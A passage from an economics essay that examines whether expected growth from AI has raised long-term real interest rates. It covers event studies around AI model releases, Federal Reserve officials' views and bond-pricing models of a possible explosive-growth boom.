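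On this assumption, one more point of growth raises the return by about half a point through household demand. If growth also made everyone's pay rise faster, as in the Ramsey rule, the effect would be over two points. Auclert and colleagues consider an effect that large hard to reconcile with the experience of fast-growing countries, where real rates have not jumped and foreign borrowing has not been heavy. That is a fair argument against a strong effect, though government controls on interest rates and foreign borrowing may have hidden such an effect in some of these countries.

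### Ageing against government debt

Auclert and colleagues project asset demand to 2100 by holding most influences at their current levels and letting the population age. Ageing alone raises the demand for assets by about 220% of GDP. The delayed effects of past inequality and productivity growth bring the increase to about 300% of GDP, which would lower the average return by 1.2 percentage points if the supply of assets did not change.

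But ageing also raises government spending. At current benefit levels, the cost of Social Security and public health care rises from 11% of GDP to almost 20%. Without higher taxes or lower benefits, government debt would grow by more than 500% of GDP by 2100, and returns would have to rise. In the main projection, the United States could stabilise its debt at about 250% of GDP without paying higher real rates than today, but only with tax rises or spending cuts worth around 12% of GDP a year.

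That projection assumes that the gap between the yield on government debt and other returns stays constant. If government bonds lose some of their convenience yield as they become more plentiful, the government has to pay a higher interest rate. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises the rate by 2 basis points, compared with about 0.6 in the main projection. With the higher figure and debt at 250% of GDP, the safe real rate would be more than 4% in 2100, or 2.75% if older savers' preference for safe assets continues. If the government instead held debt at about 100% of GDP, the safe rate in the main projection would be about 0.3%. Productivity growth follows the same path in all of these cases.

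## Did expected growth from AI raise real rates after 2020?

Expected growth from AI was probably not the main reason real rates rose after 2020. Part of the rise came before most investors paid attention to AI, and bond yields have tended to fall when companies released major AI models. But studies of release dates would miss a gradual change in expectations, and they provide little evidence about the effect of borrowing to pay for data centres. AI may therefore still have pushed rates up somewhat.

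### When r* rose

The long decline in r* ended in 2020 or 2021. Christensen and Rudebusch's four bond-based estimates reached their lowest points between August 2020 and November 2021, and by September 2025 they were 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points higher. Forecasters in the Blue Chip survey had lowered their estimate by just over two points before the pandemic and have since raised it by one point.

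Most of the increase in the bond-based estimates came between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of ordinary investors after OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. Before then, few Americans searched for "artificial intelligence" on Google. Expected growth from AI therefore cannot explain the first part of the rise, though it could have contributed to the rest.

Estimates of r* have also risen in many other countries. This is consistent with the AI explanation, because where capital moves freely, faster expected growth in the United States would raise real rates elsewhere too. Heavy borrowing by the American government, the other popular explanation, would have the same effect.

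### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, made the standard case that AI will raise the neutral rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. He had modestly raised his long-run estimate of the neutral rate in 2025 because productivity was growing faster. He concluded that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate*, 2026). Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, had made much the same argument eleven days earlier.

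Kevin Warsh, who became Federal Reserve chair later in 2026, and Stephen Miran, a governor when he set out his views in 2025, drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI cuts production costs so much that it lowers inflation regardless of demand. Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". In their view, if the economy's capacity keeps growing quickly, the Fed can hold real rates low for some time without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch interpret this as a claim that AI lowers r* itself.

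Lisa Cook, another governor, took a position between the two in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* (Cook, 2026). She noted that firms were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past twenty years. This spending may have raised the neutral rate for now, but the rate could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if AI shifts income towards well-off people.

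The disagreement is partly about how much growth to expect. Barr cites a study in which AI adds 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth over the next decade, and mentions other estimates that are much smaller or larger. If real rates rise one-for-one with expected growth, they would rise by 0.3 to 0.9 points, or somewhat more if firms also added equipment. If they rise by half as much as expected growth, which is closer to the cross-country data, the increase would be 0.15 to 0.45 points. So even if investors fully believed the study, AI would probably explain only part of the rise in r*.

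It is also unclear whether AI has raised productivity yet. Output per hour in American business has grown by about 2.5% a year since 2023, according to the Chicago Fed, compared with 1.1% from 2011 to 2019. But Barr dates the acceleration to the pandemic, when firms short of workers bought labour-saving equipment and many people started new businesses. Only 17% of firms in a Census Bureau survey were using AI in December 2025.

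By the autumn of 2026 the immediate concern was inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centre construction for faster price rises, because it had sharply increased demand for chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Several policymakers signalled support for further rate increases. At a conference in November, Warsh said that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of job losses and a fall in share prices, but did not mention inflation.

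### Why it matters whether people see the growth coming

In the Chicago Fed's simulations, a productivity boom that adds one percentage point to annual growth can both lower inflation and raise the neutral rate. The central bank raises its nominal rate if people foresee the extra growth and cuts it if they do not.

Inflation falls by about the same amount in both cases, because firms' costs fall either way, and output rises by about the same amount above its natural level. The central bank's response to inflation and output must therefore be similar too, and nearly all of the 1.25-point difference between the two results comes from the neutral rate:

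| Effect on the nominal rate | Growth foreseen | Growth a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the neutral rate | about +1.25 points | 0 |
| Response to inflation and output | about −0.75 points | about −0.75 points |
| Total | about +0.5 points | about −0.75 points |

Warsh and Miran's argument fits the second row, while Barr and Jefferson's fits the first. In this model, the nominal rate would stay the same if people foresaw about 60% of the extra growth. But the neutral rate, r*, does not fall in either case, so the simulations don't support the idea that faster growth lowers it.

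The Chicago Fed economists also simulated a central bank that ignores the change in the neutral rate and waits for inflation before responding. In the simulation, households that expect to be richer start spending before the extra output exists, which raises inflation. The bank eventually has to raise its rate by more than if it had acted at once.

Christopher Waller had objected that households might be slow to change their spending habits. Giving the simulated households strong habits smoothed their consumption but did not change the main results. Raising the share of hand-to-mouth households from a third to 99% did not change them either, but this offers little reassurance because it mainly shows how heavily the model relies on a few savers with perfect foresight.

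### What happened to r* around fiscal and AI news

If investors raised their estimates of r* because they expected growth from AI, r* should have risen on days when good news about AI arrived. Christensen and Rudebusch looked for this effect in their daily estimates. They added up the changes in r* within three-day windows, from the day before each event to the day after, and compared the total with the change over all days.

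Their 26 AI events are releases of major models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from ChatGPT to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The 52 fiscal events, which run from January 2020 to September 2025, include cost estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, the Georgia elections that gave Democrats control of the Senate in January 2021, and the passage of a large tax law in July 2025. The table gives each estimate's change, in basis points, from its lowest point to September 2025.

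| Bond-based estimate | All days | Fiscal news | AI releases | Federal Reserve meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and linked bonds | +96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| Ordinary and linked bonds, with surveys | +147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| Linked bonds only | +123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| Linked bonds, adjusted for liquidity | +100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | +116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

r* fell around AI releases in all four estimates, and the declines were spread across many releases rather than one or two days. Three of the four declines are statistically significant at the 10% level, but only one is at the 5% level, and all four estimates use much the same bonds. The evidence against a large rise is stronger than the evidence for a fall. None of the 95% confidence intervals includes a total increase of more than about five basis points, which is tiny compared with a rise in r* of more than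 a point.

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise. This estimate is probably generous, since Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately chose a long list of events, and none of the average daily changes is statistically significant. The event windows contain about a tenth of all trading days, so about a tenth of the rise would have occurred in them even if it had been steady and unrelated to fiscal news.

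Fiscal news had a clearer effect on ordinary bond yields. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by a total of about 65 basis points in the fiscal windows, while the budget office's projection of debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP. That is roughly 3 basis points per percentage point of debt, in line with earlier studies. Because r* moved so little, much of the rise in yields must have come from the term premium or compensation for inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch also cite a larger effect found by Roberto Gomez-Cram, Howard Kung and Hanno Lustig, whose research shows ten-year inflation-linked yields rising by about half a percentage point around fiscal news between February 2020 and October 2023.

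### Could investors have reacted at Federal Reserve meetings instead?

Sebastian Hillenbrand found that nearly all of the fall in long-term US yields between June 1989 and June 2021 occurred in three-day windows around meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. On other days, increases and decreases in yields roughly cancelled out.

This is not hard to explain for the period before the late 1990s, because investors were gradually learning that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low. But later declines came mostly from real yields, and in standard theory a central bank cannot affect real rates in the long run. Christensen and Rudebusch repeated the exercise for July 1997 to December 2019. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.65 basis points a day in the windows around the meetings, or about 3.6 percentage points in total, and by only 0.01 basis points a day at other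 times. Their bond-based estimates of r* also fell mainly in those windows.

Hillenbrand's explanation is that investors learn about the economy's long-run prospects from the Federal Reserve's decisions and forecasts. The Fed has no special power over long-run growth, but it employs many economists, and its meetings give everyone a reason to reconsider those prospects at the same time. If so, investors might have read about a new AI model in March and changed their view of long-run rates only after the next Fed meeting. A study of rate changes around AI model release dates would then miss the effect.

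The data since 2020 do not fit this explanation. Yields have kept falling around Federal Reserve meetings while rising overall, so the three-day windows capture none of the increase in r*. In 2024 committee members raised their long-run rate forecasts several times, yet bond-based estimates of r* drifted down around their meetings. Expectations of AI growth could have changed on other days, but a delayed reaction at the meetings cannot explain why they do not appear in the AI windows.

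Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r* a puzzle. They suggest looking for global causes, such as less willingness among Asian exporters and oil producers to hold Western assets, investment in low-carbon energy, or investors' demand for more compensation after the post-pandemic inflation.

### Yields in the weeks around a release

Three days may be too short for investors to work out what a new AI model implies for the economy. Andrews and Farboodi use windows of 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release. Their sample covers 30 release dates from the same four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

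The declines typically began two or three weeks before the release. Investors could plausibly have learned about the model by then, because outside testers often had early access. METR, which evaluates AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But investors could have been reacting to something else in those weeks.

Overlap is a serious problem when the windows are long. Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, and with 30 trading days on each side, every trading day of that year falls inside at least one window. Andrews and Farboodi address this with a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They then use two placebo tests to estimate how often declines as large would occur by chance.

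In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same calendar years and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. In the other, they kept the real dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The second test allows for the fact that one company's release may prompt another's, but it leaves out releases after early July 2025. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once.

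| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which AI seemed closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which AI seemed further off | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is moderately strong in the shorter window and weak in the longer one. An average over all releases is also hard to interpret because, if investors' forecasts are sensible, some models will turn out better than they expected and others worse, and the effects on yields should partly cancel.

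The last two rows group the releases by whether a forecast of AI progress moved earlier or later. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, more than 1,900 people have predicted when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between changes in the forecast date and changes in the ten-year linked yield was 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the date moved earlier by the most. In the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

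This pattern makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore tried leaving out every possible set of one, two or three releases. The declines around good news remained, but some lost statistical significance. The declines at longer maturities also remained after controls for surprises in economic data, share price volatility and the tone of the news. Long-term yields fell more than they did around randomly chosen Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

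The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by ten basis points, yields would have fallen by three percentage points in three years. Real yields did not fall nearly that much, so either the declines faded after six weeks, other forces were pushing yields up strongly, or the estimates are too high.

### Did investors expect slower growth?

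Under the Ramsey rule, a lower real rate means lower expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate how much lower, using a simple model in which one typical household stands for everyone. They look at real rates on loans that start ten years from now, to allow time for AI to affect growth. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other times. The model uses a relative risk aversion of 2, which corresponds to σ = 0.5, so each point of growth moves the rate by two points:

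fall in expected growth = 0.098 × 0.5 ≈ 0.049 percentage points a year

Over 30 releases, the estimated fall in expected growth adds up to 1.47 percentage points a year, most of the growth in output per person that rich countries averaged over the past century. It is hard to believe that investors came to expect near-stagnation because AI was improving faster than they had thought. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimate seems surprisingly large and consider some of the model's assumptions implausible.

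The same fall in rates could mean that investors thought an extreme outcome had become less likely, such as human extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. A bond would be worthless to its owner in either case, so investors who thought such an outcome less likely would accept a lower yield. The fall of 0.098 points would correspond to an equal fall in the yearly probability. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, and extreme outcomes would make both equally worthless.

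That change in relative prices suggests investors expected somewhat lower inflation in the long run, as Warsh's argument implies. But this is only weak support, because expected inflation, measured by the difference between the two yields, fell more consistently around disappointing releases than around good ones.

Greater uncertainty about growth might also lower yields, because people save more as a precaution. If investors became less sure of the long-run growth rate, ten-year rates should fall more than one-year rates, because an error in a growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi find almost no such difference, so this kind of uncertainty probably explains little of the decline. A small chance of an ordinary economic disaster, in which people survive and bonds still pay, could also lower yields, but their model does not allow for it.

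### How good news about AI could lower yields

Several economists have suggested why investors could expect faster growth and still accept lower bond yields. Caleb Maresca starts from the fact that different people own shares and bonds. If AI makes shareholders richer but reduces the value of other people's work, the people whose saving determines bond yields may expect to consume less even as the economy grows faster. They would then save more, which would lower the safe rate.

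In Ricardo Caballero's account, the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates help keep share prices and AI investment high. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one holds even if everyone expects to be better off. It also resembles the saving glut of the rich, which probably lowered returns over recent decades.

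Both explanations require AI news to make some investors richer. Yet Andrews and Farboodi find no consistent change in the S&P 500 index, or in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, around good or bad releases. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because share prices move so much over six weeks that a gain of one or two per cent would be hard to detect, and because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in those years.

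Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren compared closed models, which only the company that built them can run or rent out, with open ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This is roughly what Maresca or Caballero would predict if the profits from a closed model go mainly to its owners, while an open model spreads the benefits more widely. But nobody has shown that investors were thinking about who would gain, and few of the open models came from frontier companies. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, yields still fall around good news, but the result is less statistically significant.

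Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes American government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, making the debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield. Two of Andrews and Farboodi's results count against this explanation. The price of insuring US government debt against default for five years hardly changed around releases, apart from some movement early in the window. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around good news, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. The second result is not decisive, because good news about AI might make companies safer too.

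In the three days around AI releases, the real yield on inflation-linked bonds for the period five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about 63 basis points, while Christensen and Rudebusch's estimate of r* for the same period fell by 28. By their estimates, lower expected real rates therefore account for less than half of the decline, and risk and liquidity premiums account for the rest. Safer government debt might explain the change in premiums, but it does not explain the fall in r* well.

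They also looked outside the bond market, but found no support in saving rates or forecasters' inflation expectations for the explanations based on precaution or falling inflation. The evidence does not clearly favor any one mechanism, and more than one may be operating.

None of the explanations easily accounts for the difference between good and bad news. If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise after bad news. The "bad" releases may have been good news too, only less so. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases that Andrews and Farboodi classify as good news, and by 0.5 points around the other 13. However, almost all of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the probability was above 95% and had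 little room to rise.

### What release dates miss

Investors learn about AI not only from model releases but also from companies' results, rumours and seeing the technology used in their own offices. If a new model is as impressive as they expected, they learn nothing new from its release, even though their expectations may have risen a great deal in the months before.

A gradual rise of this kind could be large and still be undetectable in daily data. Outside the AI windows, the ten-year linked yield rose by an average of 0.19 basis points a day from 2020 to September 2025, with a standard error of about 0.14. If growing confidence in AI had added 0.07 basis points a day from the launch of ChatGPT onwards, it would have raised real yields by half a percentage point over the roughly 700 trading days to September 2025. Yet the daily effect would have been only half the standard error, too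 small to distinguish from noise.

Release dates are also a poor guide to the demand for capital. Andrews and Farboodi note that good news about productivity should make firms want to invest more and so raise real rates, the opposite of what they observe. But firms rarely decide to build a data centre in the week a model comes out. They sign contracts and issue bonds over months, and investors hear about the spending mainly when companies publish their plans and results. Good news can even delay investment if firms wait for better equipment before committing money they cannot get back.

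Borrowing for AI investment is large enough to affect real rates, though perhaps not enough to explain most of the rise in r*. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, or about 3% of a year's US GDP. Government debt raises real rates by about 3.5 basis points for each percentage point of GDP. If AI debt has the same effect, it would raise them by roughly 10 basis points. The full effect is probably larger, because other estimates of the borrowing are higher and firms also pay for data centres out of profits that they might otherwise have saved.

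Household spending adds to the upward pressure on real rates. Musalem observes that the rising share prices of AI companies have made households wealthier and encouraged them to spend more, even though the data do not yet show a permanent rise in productivity growth. AI could therefore raise real rates before anyone knows whether faster growth will arrive. Rates could also fall back once the data centres are finished, as Cook suggests, even if growth does pick up.

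## What can long-term real rates show about expectations of transformative AI?

Long-term real rates are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth from AI within the next few years. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors see a smaller chance of such growth. A 10% chance of explosive growth starting in ten years would raise a 30-year real yield by only about a third of a percentage point, and in November 2026 the ten-year real yield moved almost that much in ten days.

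### The 2023 argument

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses bond yields to judge when investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A common benchmark for transformative AI is economic growth of 30% a year, which implies a real rate of 31% under the Ramsey rule, the paper's starting point. Real rates would also rise if people expected human extinction, because they would have no reason to save.

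The next premise is that long-term real rates were low. The US 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Investors who expected to become far richer within the life of these bonds would not have accepted such low yields.

They also assume that markets make good use of public information. In one of their examples, the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. The shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% after the government announced the first tests, while those of companies producing other candidate metals had not moved.

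If all these premises hold, transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. If markets are wrong, anyone who recognizes the error can profit by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimate the potential gain in the Treasury market alone at about $1 trillion, assuming long-term rates should have been three percentage points higher.

They also built a model in which growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, with some probability each year. With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Other assumptions raise it:

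| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The real rate rises by roughly the yearly probability. For example, a 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year and adds 6.5 percentage points.

Real yields have risen a lot since then. The 30-year real yield reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury resumed selling 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). Buyers at a 30-year auction on 20 August accepted 2.973% (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

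Halperin has not changed his conclusion. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded in March 2026, he said a 30-year real yield of 2.75% was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks investors do not expect 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, although he considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run. He is right that 2.75% is within historical norms, since the 30-year yield peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, though thin trading exaggerated its swings in those years.

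### What a 30-year bond is worth if growth might explode

Suppose a bond makes a single payment of one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. With σ = 1 (log utility) and impatience of 1%, the bond yields 2% and costs about 55 cents today if everyone expects consumption per person to grow by 1% a year.

Now suppose there is a probability p that growth jumps to 30% after year ten and stays there. If it does, people end up consuming almost 450 times as much as today, instead of 1.35 times as much, and an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them. If they knew the jump was coming, they would pay less than a fifth of a cent for the bond.

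With p = 10%, the bond is worth 55 cents in nine cases out of ten and practically nothing in the tenth, so its price falls by about 10%, to 49.4 cents. Spread over 30 years, that is a small change in the yield:

rise in the yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / 30

A tempting shortcut is to work out how much the boom adds to average expected growth and multiply that by a slope from the cross-country data. With p = 10%, expected growth over the 30 years is 2.9% a year instead of 1%. The slopes estimated from changes in growth forecasts averaged 0.53, which gives a rise of about one percentage point:

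| Chance of the boom | Average expected growth | Rise in the yield, bond example | Rise in the yield, slope of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 0.35 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 10.7% | 2.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 90% | 18.4% | 7.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 100% | 20.3% | 19.3 points | 10.2 points |

The shortcut overstates the effect whenever the boom is uncertain. A small chance of an enormous boom can raise average growth a lot, but it can lower the bond's price by no more than the boom's probability, because at worst the boom makes the payment worthless. When the boom is certain, the shortcut understates the effect, because with σ = 1 each point of certain growth adds a full point to the yield.

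For the same reason, the speed of the boom hardly affects the yield. A 10% chance of a boom would raise the yield by 0.29 percentage points if growth jumped to 10% a year, compared with 0.35 points if it jumped to 30%. Economists disagree widely about the value of σ, but it also has little effect. Any σ between 0.5 and 2 gives a rise of 0.33 to 0.35 points for a 10% chance of the 30% boom.

But the yield alone doesn't show whether investors see a chance of a boom or are certain of a modest improvement in growth. If they were sure that growth would rise from 1% to 3% after year ten, the yield would rise by 1.3 points. It would rise by the same amount if they saw a one-in-three chance of the 30% boom.

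### Would explosive growth drown out everything else?

Ageing, government debt and demand for safe assets also move real rates. Chow and colleagues argue that expected growth of 30% a year would move rates enough to outweigh these influences. This is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth, because real yields would then rise by 19 percentage points, and no other influence has ever raised them that much in a rich country. At lower probabilities, the effect would be too small to outweigh the other influences.

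The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). This rise of 0.29 percentage points is nearly as much as a 10% chance of the boom would add to the 30-year yield. Over recent decades, ageing and demand for safe assets each probably moved real rates by more than twice that rise.

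The 2.3-point rise corresponding to p = 50% would be large but not unprecedented. In 2022 the 30-year real yield rose by two points, from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, and they are probably right. Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* records a low of −0.44% in November 2021, and by July 2026 the yield had risen 3.5 points from that low. Investors would have to put the chance of the boom at about 65% for its effect on the yield to outweigh a movement of that size.

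To infer a probability from today's yield, one also has to know what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI. Suppose the actual yield is 3%. The bond example then gives these answers:

| 30-year real yield without AI | Implied chance of the boom |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 50% |
| 1.1% | 43% |
| 2.0% | 26% |
| 2.7% | 9% |

None of these starting points is absurd. The average 30-year yield in Multpl's data is 1.14%, while Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8% without AI. The model's estimate for 2022 was 1.2 percentage points too high. Chow and colleagues argue that errors in the level of the yield do not affect the model's estimate of how much AI changes it. That is a reasonable claim about the model, but it does not help an investor who sees only the actual yield and has to guess how much of it is due to AI.

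Shorter bonds are more informative about very early dates, because the fall in price is spread over fewer years. A 50% chance that 30% growth begins two years from now would raise a ten-year real yield by about six percentage points. That yield is now just under 3%, so if investors held this belief, the yield without AI would have to be about −3%, far below any recorded for American inflation-linked bonds. Investors as a group therefore cannot both hold this belief and price bonds as the Ramsey rule requires.

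The efficient-markets argument is also weaker when the probability of transformative AI is modest. An investor who sees a 10% chance that everyone else ignores should think the 30-year bond is overpriced by about 10%. The investor can bet against the bond and profit once others agree, but a two-percentage-point fall in yields, for whatever reason, would raise its price by about 80% and could wipe out the bet before then. Chow and colleagues themselves warn that the market might move the wrong way before it corrects. Few investors would take on enough of that risk to correct the price when the possible gain is only 10%.

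### Can small changes in growth tell us about 30% growth?

Chow and colleagues estimated the slope of 0.53 using only revisions to growth forecasts of up to half a percentage point. A jump in expected growth from 1% to 30% is 58 times that limit. They acknowledge that a straight line fitted to past data may not hold for a change this big.

This objection invalidates the shortcut in the last column of the bond table. It does not refute the 2023 argument, because the numbers in that argument come from the Ramsey rule and the data serve only to support the direction of the effect. But it means that only theory supports the size of the effect at 30% growth. The nearest historical comparison, the industrial revolution, raised growth by about two points over the centuries without a visible rise in real rates.

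A boom on this scale might also change things the simple rule holds fixed, such as who gets the income. If only a small group expects to become rich, everyone else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the future winners' desire to spend would dominate. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people gaining. The first reply works well if the winners are already wealthy, but people who will become rich only later have few assets to sell and may find it hard to borrow.

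In January 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published another objection, Nicholas Decker's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Decker argues that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly but their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates could be the sign that transformative AI is coming.

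Whether this follows depends on σ, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years. Suppose every good becomes twice as good at the same price. A dollar then buys twice as much quality, but people already enjoy twice as much, so they value each extra unit less. The two effects multiply the value of a future dollar by 2^(1 − 1/σ). With σ = 1, they cancel exactly and saving does not change. A future dollar becomes more valuable, as Decker suggests, only if σ is above 1. With σ = 2, its value rises by about 40%, while with σ = 0.5, it falls by half.

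His case is stronger for goods that have no present equivalent. Someone who expects an expensive cure for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save for it. But rates would fall only if this wish to save outweighed the effect of fast growth in ordinary consumption. The objection shows that technology could advance very quickly without raising bond yields, but not that low yields are a sign of rapid progress.

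### What forecasters expect

Surveys also provide evidence about expected growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), including Halperin, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and annual US growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

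Karger and colleagues also asked experts about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The experts expected growth of only about 4% in that scenario. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

The 2023 argument defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, so yields can be low because investors doubt either that AI will be very capable or that capable AI will bring explosive growth. The survey suggests that the second doubt is common. An investor could expect AI to outperform people at most tasks within five years, forecast growth of 4%, and consider a real yield of 3% reasonable.

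But medians hide unlikely outcomes. If every respondent saw a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2.5% growth, the median best guess might still be 2.5%, even though expected growth would be more than 5%.

### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, their investment from 2024 to 2027 totals about $2.45 trillion. The Wachters ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even.

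They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the spending in 2022 just replaced it. The companies then owned equipment worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity. After allowing for replacements, the planned spending makes sense only if both have grown by a factor of about 2.7:

(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

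AI is still a small part of the economy, so this one boom adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. The Wachters then allow for a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more boom raises the total gain in GDP to about 20%, and two raise it to 58%.

The estimate of expected long-run growth after 2030, about 7% a year, comes from share prices, not from investment. It combines a dividend yield of about 1% with a required return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify current prices. This estimate is fragile, because if investors required a return of only 7%, dividends would need to grow by only 6%. Dividends per share also rise when companies buy back their own shares, so total profits could grow more slowly than dividends per share. In the model, the whole economy grows at this pace only after AI dominates it.

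The investment figures are better evidence because companies have committed a great deal of money. They still reflect only what managers believe, and managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the spending with the fibre-optic networks that companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. They also note that each of the five companies may be investing as if it will win a market that they cannot all win.

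In this model, the safe real rate may barely rise even if the optimists are right. The Wachters set σ = 1 and assume a 4% chance of a new boom each year. Once AI dominates the economy, these booms add about 3.7 points to average annual consumption growth. With log utility, the safe rate rises by about two points. With risk aversion of 3, it rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points.

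The reason is the same as in the bond example. A boom comes once every 25 years on average, and savers who dislike risk care most about the long stretches without one. Their demand for safe bonds offsets most of the effect of higher average growth.

The yield on government bonds might rise even less, because faster growth would lower the risk of default. If growth were two percentage points faster for 30 years and budgets were the same apart from interest, American government debt would end at about 65% of GDP instead of 120%. The Wachters estimate that the lower default risk could take 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points off the yield.

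The median growth forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey is 0.5 to 0.8 points above the usual baselines. If real yields rise by 0.5 to 1 point for each additional point of expected growth, that forecast should raise them by roughly a quarter to three quarters of a point. The Wachters' much more extreme scenario raises the safe rate by about half a point. A half-point rise in real yields is therefore compatible with both views, even though they differ enormously about what AI will do.

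### Which patterns would point to AI?

The level of one yield cannot show why it changed, but AI, government borrowing and ageing should leave different traces elsewhere:

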